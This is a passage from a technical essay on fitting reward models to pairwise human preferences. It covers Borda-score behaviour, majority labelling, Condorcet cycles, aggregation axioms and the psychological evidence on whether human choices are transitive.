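One experiment tested the theory on options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number. An option at 0.8 or above was worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. Every option's average value therefore equalled its number, which made option 1 the best. But the scores from ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count, the average share of other options that an option beats, rather than the average value. An option just below 0.8 beats 90% of the others on average,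 while option 1 beats only 55%, about the same as option 0.45.

Because the coin is fair, option 1 ties with every option below 0.8, and these ties violate weak transitivity. But if the coin gave the high value 51% of the time, weak transitivity would hold, with option 1 ranked first. The Borda scores would hardly change, so this would be a larger version of the first example.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version, the distribution is Gaussian, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and p(A,B) is the Gaussian counterpart of the logistic function applied to

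(μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²).

The choice probability is at least 1/2 exactly when A's mean is at least as high as B's, so the means always rank the options as the majority would. The model can fit the first example as closely as we like by giving A a very wide distribution with the highest mean. The developer then has to choose between the two readings. Ranking by the mean puts A first, while ranking by a low quantile puts B first because it penalises answers that some people hate.

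They tried the second approach on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The reward model didn't know which question the annotator had answered. They then measured how often each model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers:

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with annotators on helpfulness |
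|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian, both, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, both, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The categorical version assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels instead of fitting a Gaussian. Using low quantiles with this version roughly halved the failure rate but reduced accuracy on helpfulness by two points. This is evidence that a single score hides disagreements that matter, though the test covers only one dataset, and the researchers already knew what the disagreement in it was about.

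### When people compare only some of the pairs

Strong transitivity guarantees the right order only if the comparisons cover the pairs evenly enough. Take four answers with these choice probabilities:

- p(A,B) = p(B,C) = 0.55
- p(A,C) = p(C,D) = 0.6
- p(A,D) = p(B,D) = 0.99

Strong transitivity holds, and the order is A, B, C, D. If people compare all six pairs equally often, the Borda scores are 2.14, 1.99, 1.45 and 0.42, so the reward model gets the order right.

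Now suppose that people compare only A with C, C with D, and B with D. The model can fit all three score gaps exactly. A choice probability of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of 0.405, and one of 0.99 to a gap of 4.595. If D scores 0, then C scores 0.405, A scores 0.811 and B scores 4.595. The fitted model predicts that people will prefer B to A 98% of the time, but the true figure is 45%.

The model estimates A's chance of beating D by adding the reward gap between A and C to the reward gap between C and D. This gives 69%, but the true figure is 99%. Checking the model on new comparisons of the same three pairs wouldn't reveal the error, because it predicts those perfectly and nobody compared A with D.

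Choices that fit Thurstone's model can cause the same problem, even though differences between scores add in that model. Suppose A beats C and C beats D, each 90% of the time, and B beats D 99.2% of the time. Under Thurstone's model, A should then beat B 56% or 57% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the two gaps between A and D add up to 4.39, while the single gap between B and D is about 4.8, so B scores higher than A. The choice between the two curves hardly matters for probabilities near 0.6, but it can decide the order when a score depends on a chain of lopsided comparisons.

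If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, any set of comparisons that links all the options gives the right order once there is enough data. Otherwise, the fitted order can depend on which pairs are compared. Xiao and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Ritesh Noothigattu, Dominik Peters and Ariel Procaccia with first showing that the fit can contradict a consistent set of majorities. The 2020 paper's counterexample also relied on comparing some pairs more often than others.

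Data for language models are even sparser. According to Sun and colleagues, estimating N separate scores from random pairs requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N, but each response typically appears in only one comparison. When pairs share no responses, a model can rank responses from different pairs only by using features of their text. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, but their proof assumes that a smooth reward function generates the true probabilities.

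Relying on features introduces another source of error, because the model can no longer score each response independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted reward can contradict the majority ranking even if people compare all pairs equally often. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the theorem covers a wide class of loss functions, and in the counterexample the fit reverses a pair on which every voter agrees. Different weights would have reproduced the majority ranking. The theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because they learn their features, but the Borda result doesn't describe them exactly either.

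### Taking the majority before fitting

Xiao and colleagues propose a simple fix, which is to collect several judgements of each pair, record only which response won the majority, and fit the Bradley–Terry model to these labels as if the winner had won every time. In the first example, the labels are A over B, A over C and B over C, and they no longer distinguish a 51% preference from a 99% one.

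The derivation of the Borda result works for any labels, so the fit now ranks options by their number of majority wins, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. The earlier argument that weak transitivity guarantees matching scores used the same counts, except that each one also included the option itself. If weak transitivity holds and there are no ties, the number of wins runs from n − 1 for the first of n options down to 0 for the last, so the fitted scores reproduce the majority ranking.

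If the developer records a tie as half a win for each option, tied options get equal totals and the ranking is still correct. If the developer breaks ties arbitrarily instead, only the order among tied options can change.

Xiao and colleagues' proof has a gap when the labels form a strict ranking, which is the case of interest. The proof sets the slope of the loss to zero, but in that case the loss has no minimum where the slope could be zero. Siththaranjan and colleagues' penalty on squared scores closes the gap because it guarantees a minimum without changing the ranking.

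The repair has three drawbacks. The first is that it loses information about margins. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores, the first example gives scores of 1.76 for A, 0 for B and −1.76 for C. The two gaps are equal, although the majorities were 51% and 99%. The policy depends on the size of the gaps as well as the order of the scores. With a β of 0.1, an accurate gap for a 51% majority would multiply the odds of A against B by about 1.5, while a gap of 1.76 multiplies them by about 44 million. Xiao and colleagues themselves raise a similar concern that if three people out of five prefer one response, a language model that always gives that response doesn't reflect the preferences of the other two.

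The second drawback of using majority labels is that they require more data. If people prefer A to B 51% of the time, it takes about 6,800 judgements of that pair for the recorded majority to be right with 95% probability. Training gives a mistaken majority label the same weight as a correct one. Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it needs many more labellers and much more data.

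Third, the guarantee requires majorities for every pair. In the four-answer example, the labels might cover only three of the six pairs, with A over C, C over D and B over D. A fit with a small penalty puts A above B, because A's only win is over C and B's is over the lower-ranked D. But the labels would be identical if the true order were B, A, C, D, so the fit gets the order of A and B right only by luck.

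Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF already gets these benefits, because each pair usually has only one label. The recorded share is then 0 or 1, so majority labelling changes nothing. They prove that if the labels for a prompt form a ranking, the fitted reward model reproduces that ranking, and they suggest this explains why RLHF works well in practice. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites this result alongside the Borda result, and the two can seem to contradict each other.

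In Xiao and colleagues' theorem, the "majority" for a pair is a single person's answer. Suppose we collect one label for each pair in the first example and fit the scores. B comes first 49% of the time, A 26% and C less than 1%. In the other 25%, the labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal. Each fit reflects its own labels, but B still comes first almost twice as often as A.

A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. Suppose a thousand similar prompts each have answers of types A, B and C, and each pair of answers is labelled once. The training data then has A chosen over B about 510 times and B chosen over C about 990 times. A model that can distinguish the three types fits these frequencies and produces the Borda ranking again. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about whether a trained reward model follows the majority of people.

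### Condorcet winners

A developer who only wants the best response may not need the whole ranking. A Condorcet winner, such as A in the first example, is an option that people prefer to each of the others more than half the time.

If weak transitivity holds and there are no ties, a finite set of options has a Condorcet winner, which is the option at the top of the majority ranking. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a Condorcet winner exists if the majorities contain no cycle. A path that starts at any option and keeps moving to one that beats the current option either reaches an option that nothing beats or returns to an earlier one, which makes a cycle. Without ties, an option that nothing beats is the Condorcet winner.

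A Condorcet winner can exist even when weak transitivity fails, for example if A beats B, C and D, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. Xiao and colleagues prove that fitting to majority labels still puts the Condorcet winner first. With n options, that winner has n − 1 majority wins, and each of the others has at most n − 2 because it loses to the winner. In this example, A has three wins and the others have one each, so B, C and D tie for second place.

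Weak transitivity is a stronger assumption than necessary for picking a single best response from majority labels, but it does not ensure that the ordinary fit will pick the best response. In the example, that fit ranked a Condorcet winner 49th out of 100.

Xiao and colleagues add that if the penalty for drifting from the reference model is small enough, reinforcement learning makes the winner, which has the highest reward, the most probable response. With a larger penalty, a response that the reference model strongly favours can remain more probable than the winner. Which of the two is more probable then depends on the size of the reward gap between them, and majority labels don't record how large that gap should be.

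## Pooling the comparisons of many people

A group's choice probabilities can violate weak transitivity even when every member is perfectly consistent. Developers usually pool the comparisons of many raters and fit one reward model to them, as if one person had made them all.

### Condorcet's cycle

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described the problem in 1785 in a study of voting. Here is his example with the three answers about vaccines:

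| Rater | What the rater wants | Strict order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Facts, quickly | A (plain), B (detailed), C (friendly but vague) |
| 2 | Signs of effort | B, C, A |
| 3 | Something easy to read | C, A, B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. So p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) are all 2/3.

This cycle is in the choice probabilities, so asking the same people again wouldn't remove it. Random mistakes don't remove it either. Suppose each rater follows her own Bradley–Terry model, with equal gaps between neighbouring answers in her ranking. If each rater picks the higher-ranked of two neighbours 90% of the time, the three pooled probabilities fall from 0.667 to 0.604. At 60%, they fall to 0.503, which is still above 0.5, so the cycle remains.

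The three orders don't need equal support. Only people with the order BCA prefer B to A, so p(A,B) is 1 minus their share of the group, and each of the other two probabilities is likewise 1 minus the share of one order. The majorities therefore form a cycle whenever each of the three orders has the support of less than half the people.

### Fitting a reward model to the cycle

In Condorcet's example, each answer has a Borda score of 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. If people compare all pairs equally often, all three answers therefore get the same reward, and the model predicts 1/2 for every pair. Its loss is −log(1/2) = 0.693 per comparison. A model that predicted the true probabilities would have a loss of

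−(2/3) log(2/3) − (1/3) log(1/3) = 0.637.

A developer could easily miss this difference, because three answers that everyone finds equally good would also get equal rewards and a loss of 0.693. As with the 2017 data, the developer could distinguish the two cases only by having all three pairs compared repeatedly. If 5% of the comparisons came from cycles like this one, the average loss would be only about 0.003 above the lowest possible value.

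Equal rewards do little harm in themselves, because they don't change the reference model's relative probabilities for the three answers. Unequal groups can cause more trouble. Suppose 40% of people have the order ABC, 35% have BCA and 25% have CAB. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The Borda scores are 1.05 for A, 1.10 for B and 0.85 for C, so the reward model ranks the answers B, A, C. This agrees with only one of the three majorities, while the ranking A, B, C would agree with two. The reward gap between B and A is only about 0.067. But with a β of 0.02, as for InstructGPT, the best policy would multiply the reference model's odds of B against A by nearly 30, even though 65% of people prefer A.

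### How likely cycles are

If three raters each pick one of the six strict orders at random, there are 6³ = 216 equally likely outcomes. Their majorities form a cycle only if the raters hold Condorcet's three orders or the reverse of those three. Each set can be shared out among the raters in six ways, so the probability is 12/216, or 5.6%. With more raters it rises towards

1/4 − (3/(2π)) arcsin(1/3) = 0.088,

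a classical result that goes back to the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud in 1952. Voting theorists call the assumption of random orders "impartial culture".

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* also reports a simulation that randomly drew the share of a population holding each of the six orders. About 6% of the draws produced a cycle.

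More options mean more chances for a cycle. Nine responses, the most that InstructGPT's labellers ranked at once, contain 84 sets of three. If three raters each ranked all nine responses at random, an average of 4.7 of these sets would form cycles.

Real raters agree more than this, which makes cycles rarer. Suppose three answers have Bradley–Terry scores with equal gaps, and each of three raters draws her order from the matching Plackett–Luce model, choosing from the top down:

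| Chance of preferring the better of two neighbouring answers | Average agreement between two raters | Chance that three raters' majorities form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 5.6% |
| 0.6 | 54% | 4.2% |
| 0.7 | 63% | 1.7% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 0.01% |

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which in this model corresponds to a cycle in about one in 200 sets of three. This estimate is rough because an average agreement rate can combine many easy pairs with a few near-ties, and cycles are more common among near-ties.

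A shared ranking reduces the chance of a cycle even more in large groups. In every row except the first, that chance falls towards zero as the number of raters grows. But adding raters doesn't prevent a cycle if the group consists of factions like Condorcet's.

### Single-peaked preferences

People can disagree widely without producing a cycle if their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed on one line so that each person likes them less as they get further from her favourite in either direction. For example, suppose A is now a short answer, B a medium one and C a long one, and they differ only in length. Some people prefer short answers and others long ones, but nobody puts the medium answer last.

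That is enough to rule out a cycle. Anyone who prefers A to B must have the order ABC, because nobody ranks B last. So if A beats B, more than half of the people have this order, and A also beats C. By the same argument, if C beats B, then C also beats A. One possible cycle requires A to beat B and C to beat A, and the other requires C to beat B and A to beat C, so neither can occur. In Condorcet's example, by contrast, each answer is last in somebody's order.

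The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that single-peaked preferences give a transitive majority relation for any number of options if the number of people is odd. With an even number of people, ties can break weak transitivity. If one person ranks the options ABC and another ranks them BCA, A ties with both B and C, but B beats C.

Responses usually differ in accuracy, tone and detail as well as length, and one line may not capture all of these differences. Even when preferences are single-peaked, the reward model can rank options differently from the majority. In the earlier example of five people ranking three colours, nobody put red last, so their preferences were single-peaked with red in the middle. The reward model still scored red above blue, the majority winner.

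### Many responses and few raters

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. The theorem assumes at least three raters, each with a strict order over all n responses. They draw these orders independently, either uniformly at random or by the Plackett–Luce procedure used in the table above. In the second case, every response has a positive weight, the exponential of its score, and all weights lie between two fixed bounds. The probability that the raters' majorities contain a cycle is then at least

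1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on n.

The probability rises so fast because the responses can be divided into separate sets of three, and under these assumptions each set has an independent chance of containing a cycle. With three raters and random orders, that chance is 1/18. A hundred responses contain 33 separate sets, so the probability of a cycle is at least about 85%. With 300 responses, it is at least about 99.7%. Unequal weights lower the chance for each set, but the bounds keep it from falling to zero.

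The paper concludes that reward models can't accurately capture human preferences in this setting, but whether that follows depends on whose preferences the model should represent. Under the theorem's assumptions, the probability that a newly drawn rater prefers A to B is A's weight divided by the combined weight of A and B. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the wider population's choice probabilities satisfy weak transitivity. The cycles appear only because a few raters are an imperfect sample. No reward model can represent those raters' majority preferences when they form a cycle. But if the goal is to represent the larger population, comparisons from enough raters would recover the right scores.

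Real raters only partly meet the theorem's assumptions. Developers often use few raters, and a language model can write many responses of similar quality, as the bounded weights require. But raters reverse some of their own choices, so they don't have one fixed order, and they rarely judge every pair. They may also belong to groups with different priorities, so that their orders don't come from one shared distribution. The problem is then worse than the theorem suggests, because factions like Condorcet's produce a cycle in the population itself, which hiring more raters doesn't remove.

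The same paper shows that a Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely as the number of responses, n, grows. With three raters, the probability that one exists shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The probability still goes to zero if one response has a much larger weight than the rest, provided that weight stays within the fixed bounds, and even if a minority of the raters rank the responses arbitrarily.

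### Axioms for reward models

Voting theorists evaluate methods of pooling preferences by axioms, which are properties they think a good method should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* brought this approach to reward models whose scores depend on features of the responses. Four axioms matter most here:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers A to B, then A gets the higher reward.
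- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majorities form a strict ranking, the rewards reproduce it.
- Majority consistency: if more than half of the raters put the same response first, it gets the highest reward.
- Condorcet consistency: if there is a Condorcet winner, it gets the highest reward.

A developer would want pairwise majority consistency whenever weak transitivity holds without ties. The property imposes no requirement if the majorities form a cycle.

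Suppose first that the model can give each response any score, and that every rater has a strict order over all the responses. The standard fit then satisfies Pareto optimality, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda score. It can violate the other three axioms, and in the colour example it violates all three. Blue is the first choice of three of the five people, the Condorcet winner and the top of the majority ranking, but the fit does not rank it first.

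Pareto optimality can fail too, as in the counterexample mentioned earlier, when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why with an example that needs only one rater. Here is a version with numbers, in which the rater gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1:

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Rater's score |
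|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rater ranks three answers A, B, C, from best to worst. A reward model is then fitted with two weights whose squares must sum to 1. The first feature clearly separates A from the other two answers, so the fit puts almost all the weight on it. This places B just below C, contradicting the rater, but B and C are so similar that the mistake adds very little to the loss. When several raters disagree, the fit can make the same kind of mistake without an explicit limit on the weights. Large gaps in reward then add a lot to the loss, because there are always some raters who prefer the lower-scoring answer.

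More flexible models don't remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency can both fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, even with two features and three raters. Their counterexample for degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10, so it grows as the model becomes more flexible. They prove a similar result for Pareto optimality in small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. These theorems show that failures are possible, but not how often they occur in large reward models.

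According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026), a linear reward with d features can reproduce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses, barring special coincidences in the feature values, but it cannot reproduce every ranking of more responses than that. For example, if length is the only feature and everyone prefers the medium-length answer, no linear reward can rank it first. A model with 768 features could match any ranking of the nine responses to one prompt, but it has to use the same weights for every prompt.

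### What the alternatives cost

Fitting a linear reward to majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency whenever some linear reward can produce the majority ranking. But *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that no linear method that uses only the majorities can guarantee Pareto optimality. The features may force such a method to reverse at least one majority, and since the majorities alone don't show which were unanimous, it may reverse a unanimous one.

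The paper's own method, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one that beats the most others by majority. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The method satisfies Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency and majority consistency. If someone moves the top response up in their order, it stays first.

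The method solves a small optimisation problem for each response it tries in each position, which could mean about two million problems for 2,000 responses. It also assumes that a linear reward can reproduce every rater's order. Otherwise, it may find no ranking that respects the unanimous pairs. The method loses separability, so two groups of raters that each produce the same ranking may produce a different one when combined. Like majority labels, it discards most of the information about margins.

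Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss but change the data. They show that, under suitable assumptions, the fit satisfies Pareto optimality for linear rewards if the compared responses all differ by the same distance in feature space and the directions in which they differ are spread evenly. To meet these conditions, developers would need unusual control over which responses people compare. Even then, pairwise majority consistency can fail.

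Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far a linear reward is from satisfying the axioms. They add a separate correction to each response's reward and find the smallest total correction that ranks every unanimous and majority pair correctly by a fixed margin. If the majority preferences form a cycle, Nasipuri and colleagues first drop enough of them to break it. The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a deployed model must score new responses with the linear part alone. A second version therefore also penalises the linear part for the pairs it ranks incorrectly.

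They tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, a language model system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 small elections, five people had ranked four of its statements. Each trial used 500 elections, and the results below are for the linear part alone:

| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry model | 2.2% | 22.7% |
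| Smallest corrections | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Corrections with a penalty | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The Bradley–Terry model rarely reversed a unanimous preference but reversed more than a fifth of the other majorities. The improvement may overstate the benefit in practice, because the researchers counted reversals among the same pairs that their methods used as constraints. With 768 features for 2,000 statements, a method that targets those pairs has a lot of flexibility to fit them. The table doesn't show how well any of the models would rank new statements.

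### Whether training needs a full ranking

One reply to these results is that raters often agree. The overall reversal rate for the Bradley–Terry model was 17.5%, which implies that about a quarter of the pairs in the Habermas Machine data were unanimous. If the five people had ranked the statements at random, only one pair in 16 would have been unanimous. Cycles should therefore be rarer than under impartial culture, though raters who agree on many pairs could still split into factions on others.

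How much raters agree also affects which axioms matter. If each rater prefers A to B with probability 0.8, independently of the others, five raters all prefer A 33% of the time, but 20 raters do so only about 1% of the time. Pareto optimality therefore rarely applies when there are many raters. Hollender and Kraiczy think it fits better when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and every pair is judged on each one. A response that is worse on every principle should then not get the higher reward.

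Another reply is that a language model needs to give good responses, not rank them all. If people compare all pairs equally often, the response with the highest fitted reward has at least an average Borda score, even when the majorities form a cycle. This means it wins at least half of its comparisons with a randomly chosen alternative. Cycles may also involve only some of the responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, without ties, the responses divide into levels, each containing either a single response or a cycle, and every response beats all those on lower levels. If the top level is a cycle of three excellent answers, it may matter little which one the policy gives. But the standard fit can favor a response from a lower level, as it did when it ranked the Condorcet winner 49th out of 100.

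Xiao and colleagues argue that because a language model produces a probability distribution over responses, its probabilities should match people's preferences, rather than aim for a ranking or a single winner. Under their proposal, if 60% of people prefer A to B, the model should give the two answers in the ratio 60 to 40. They prove that one distribution can match every pair in this way exactly when the choice probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry model, which rules out Condorcet's cycle. For any single answer in that cycle, there is another that two thirds of people prefer, but a policy that gives each answer a third of the time is preferred to any fixed answer half the time.

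## Whether human comparisons satisfy weak transitivity

Testing whether people satisfy weak transitivity requires repeated comparisons of at least three options, and psychologists have mostly used gambles. Tversky lists seven earlier experiments that tested weak transitivity, none of which found a significant violation. He set out to construct options that should produce violations.

### Tversky's gambles

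Tversky used five gambles. Each paid a sum of money if a spinner landed on the black part of a disc, and nothing otherwise:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The card gave the payoff as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the size of the black sector. The sectors of neighbouring gambles differed by 15 degrees, which is easy to ignore. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbours by payoff, and so to prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. He expected the same people to prefer e to a, because the difference in chance between those two is four times as large. The instructions for the Hopper robot can produce a cycle in the same way, with distance in place of the chance of winning.

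Not everyone chooses like this, so Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates. Each student judged the four neighbouring pairs, and the pair of a and e, three times. Tversky kept the eight students whose majority choices favoured the higher payoff in at least three of the neighbouring pairs and the higher expected value in the pair of a and e. A student who flipped a coin for every choice would pass with probability 5/32, so we would expect about three of 18 such students to pass.

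The eight students came back once a week for five weeks and judged all ten pairs four times per session, which gave 20 choices for each pair. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of each session, each student played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. The majority choices of six of the eight students formed a cycle, and Tversky's statistical test rejected weak transitivity for five of those six at the 5% level. When interviewed, one student described the predicted rule almost exactly but doubted that it could make his choices intransitive.

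The screening doesn't invalidate these results, because the test used new choices, but it makes five out of eight a poor estimate of how common cycles are. Tversky wanted to know whether reliable cycles can be produced at all, not whether preferences are transitive in general. Cycles also depend on the spacing of the options. Of another 36 students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles. When Tversky doubled the differences in the chance of winning, six did, about as many as random choices would produce.

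In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky kept 15 of 36 students and adjusted the spacing of the profiles to fit their earlier choices. With only three choices per pair, some recorded majorities would form cycles even if everyone satisfied weak transitivity. He estimated that cycles would appear in 20% of the sets of three applicants for this reason, but they appeared in 31%.

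### Comparing one feature at a time

People can produce cycles without ignoring anything. Tversky describes a more general rule, in which a person compares two options feature by feature and adds up the advantages. She prefers A to B when

φ₁(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) + φ₂(u₂(A) − u₂(B)) + … > 0,

where u₁(A) is the value of A on the first feature and φ₁ converts a difference on that feature into an advantage or disadvantage. He proves that with three or more features, this rule guarantees transitive preferences only if every φ is linear, so that a difference twice as large always counts twice as much.

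Suppose a rater scores three answers on three features, and a difference of 2 counts four times as much as a difference of 1:

| Answer | Accuracy | Tone | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Compared with B, A gains 4 points for accuracy and loses 1 each for tone and brevity, so the rater prefers A. Likewise, she prefers B to C for its tone and C to A for its brevity. If she instead scored each answer separately by adding up its feature scores, all three would get 6.

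Tversky suggests that people are more likely to evaluate options separately when they see them one at a time, and to compare them feature by feature when the display is organised by feature. An annotator who reads two answers side by side could do either. Tversky's experiments therefore give a reason to expect cycles in judgements of text, but they do not show how often cycles occur.

### The reanalysis

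Tversky's test has a statistical flaw. The test fits choice probabilities to the recorded choices twice, once with no restriction and once requiring weak transitivity. It then takes the ratio of how probable the recorded choices are under each fit. Tversky compared twice the logarithm of this ratio with standard chi-square tables. Those tables don't apply when the best-fitting probabilities lie on the boundary of what the hypothesis allows, as they do here, at 1/2.

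The boundary matters because near-ties easily produce cycles by chance. Someone with no preference among the five gambles satisfies weak transitivity, since all her choice probabilities are 1/2. But if she judged each pair an odd number of times, her majority choices would contain a cycle 88% of the time.

Tversky also overstated the statistic for some students. He moved each offending share to 1/2 and left the others unchanged, which gives 11.8 for the first student. But the ranking b, c, d, e, a fits that student's choices better and gives 9.3.

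In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne repeated the analysis with the correct distribution and found only one significant violation among the eight students. This correction had little effect on the field, according to Regenwetter and colleagues, who found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years but fewer than 25 of the correction.

Regenwetter and colleagues then tested a different condition, the triangle inequality, which must hold if a person draws a strict order at random for each choice. The choice shares of six of Tversky's eight students violated it, but only one student's did so significantly. They repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and payoffs raised to 2007 prices. They added a second set of gambles with equal expected values and a third with prizes such as coffee and paperbacks. Each student again judged every pair 20 times. Only two of the 54 sets of choices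 violated the triangle inequality significantly, both from the same student. A 5% error rate would allow for two or three.

In the same data, cycles in single answers reveal little. Five gambles form ten triples, and the students judged each pair 20 times, so each set of choices contains 200 opportunities for a cycle of three. Coin flips would produce about 50 cycles. One student's answers contained 49, yet the shares satisfied the triangle inequality perfectly. The two sets of choices with significant violations contained 29 and 46 cycles.

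Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 sets of choices pooled across people and found significant violations of the triangle inequality in only four. These results support the idea that individuals have transitive preferences on each occasion. But choices can satisfy the triangle inequality and still violate weak transitivity, so the results don't show whether one score per option could match the majority choice in each pair.

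### Replies to the reanalysis

Birnbaum agrees that the evidence against transitivity is weak, but argues that the triangle inequality can miss obvious cycles. In one of his examples, a person judges three pairs in each of 100 blocks of trials. Her answers form a cycle in 66 blocks and the opposite cycle in the other 34. She picks A over B, B over C, and C over A each 66% of the time, which satisfies the triangle inequality even though she never gives a transitive set of answers. A second person alternates between three strict orders and produces almost the same percentages.

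For a reward model, the difference between these two people doesn't matter, because no set of scores can match either one's majorities.

Birnbaum recommends looking at the whole pattern of answers in each block. However, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* points out that, for five gambles, the probabilities of all the patterns have 1,023 free parameters, compared with ten for the choice probabilities. Tversky's own data survive only as totals, without the patterns.

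With fewer options, repeating each choice within a block can help distinguish mistakes from real cycles. If a person makes an error with probability e each time, she reverses her choice when it is repeated with probability 2e(1 − e), so the frequency of reversals gives an estimate of e. *Testing transitivity in choice under risk* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2009) estimated error rates this way and found that few people repeated a cyclic pattern. It concluded that everyone in the study could have been transitive. *Risky decision making* (2016) also describes the earlier evidence for systematic cycles as not decisive.

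Other researchers think the reanalysis went too far. *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) kept weak transitivity as its criterion and fitted a simple version of Tversky's feature-by-feature rule to his data and six replications. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that a version of the rule that violates weak transitivity fitted six of Tversky's eight students well. For five of those six, weak transitivity also fitted well by Iverson and Falmagne's test, so 20 choices per pair were too few to decide between the two.

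The number of students who count as violating weak transitivity therefore depends on the method:

| Analysis of Tversky's eight students | Evidence against weak transitivity |
|---|---|
| Tversky's original test | 5 |
| Iverson and Falmagne's correction | 1 |
| Newer versions of the corrected test | 3 |
| Bayes factors | 6 |

The last two rows come from Ranyard and colleagues. The Bayes factors in the last row, which Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober calculated in 2014, compare how well weak transitivity and an unrestricted model predicted the data, after averaging over the probabilities that each model allows. Across four replications, the same kind of analysis found what Ranyard and colleagues call strong evidence against weak transitivity for over 20% of participants. Their threshold for "strong" is a factor of 0.3, at which the unrestricted model predicted the data a little over three times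 as well, and this is a modest standard for a claim about one person. However, they also note that the conventional test found no poor fit in Regenwetter and colleagues' own replication.

Some people probably have cycles in their choice probabilities when they choose between gambles designed to cause them. Other designs may produce more cycles. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) built lotteries on the same principle as Efron's dice, so that each is more likely than not to pay more than the next, and the last is more likely than not to pay more than the first. For some of these sets, a cycle was the most common pattern, even after they considered explanations based on random but transitive choice. None of these studies sampled ordinary options at random, so their rates of cycles don't carry over to answers written by a language model.

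### Comparisons used to train AI systems

Data from RLHF contain plenty of inconsistency, but they rarely have the structure needed to reveal a cycle. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked 14 students to compare 400 pairs of English translations of German sentences, with the option of stating no preference. The students saw 100 of the pairs twice, so the researchers could measure how often students agreed with themselves and with one another.

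The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On average, students agreed with themselves at 0.51 and with one another at 0.24. If there had been only two possible answers, both equally common, these values would mean agreement in about 75% and 62% of cases. For another 16 students, who rated single translations from 1 to 5, the values were 0.40 and 0.23. The difference in self-agreement between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, so comparisons had no clear advantage over ratings.

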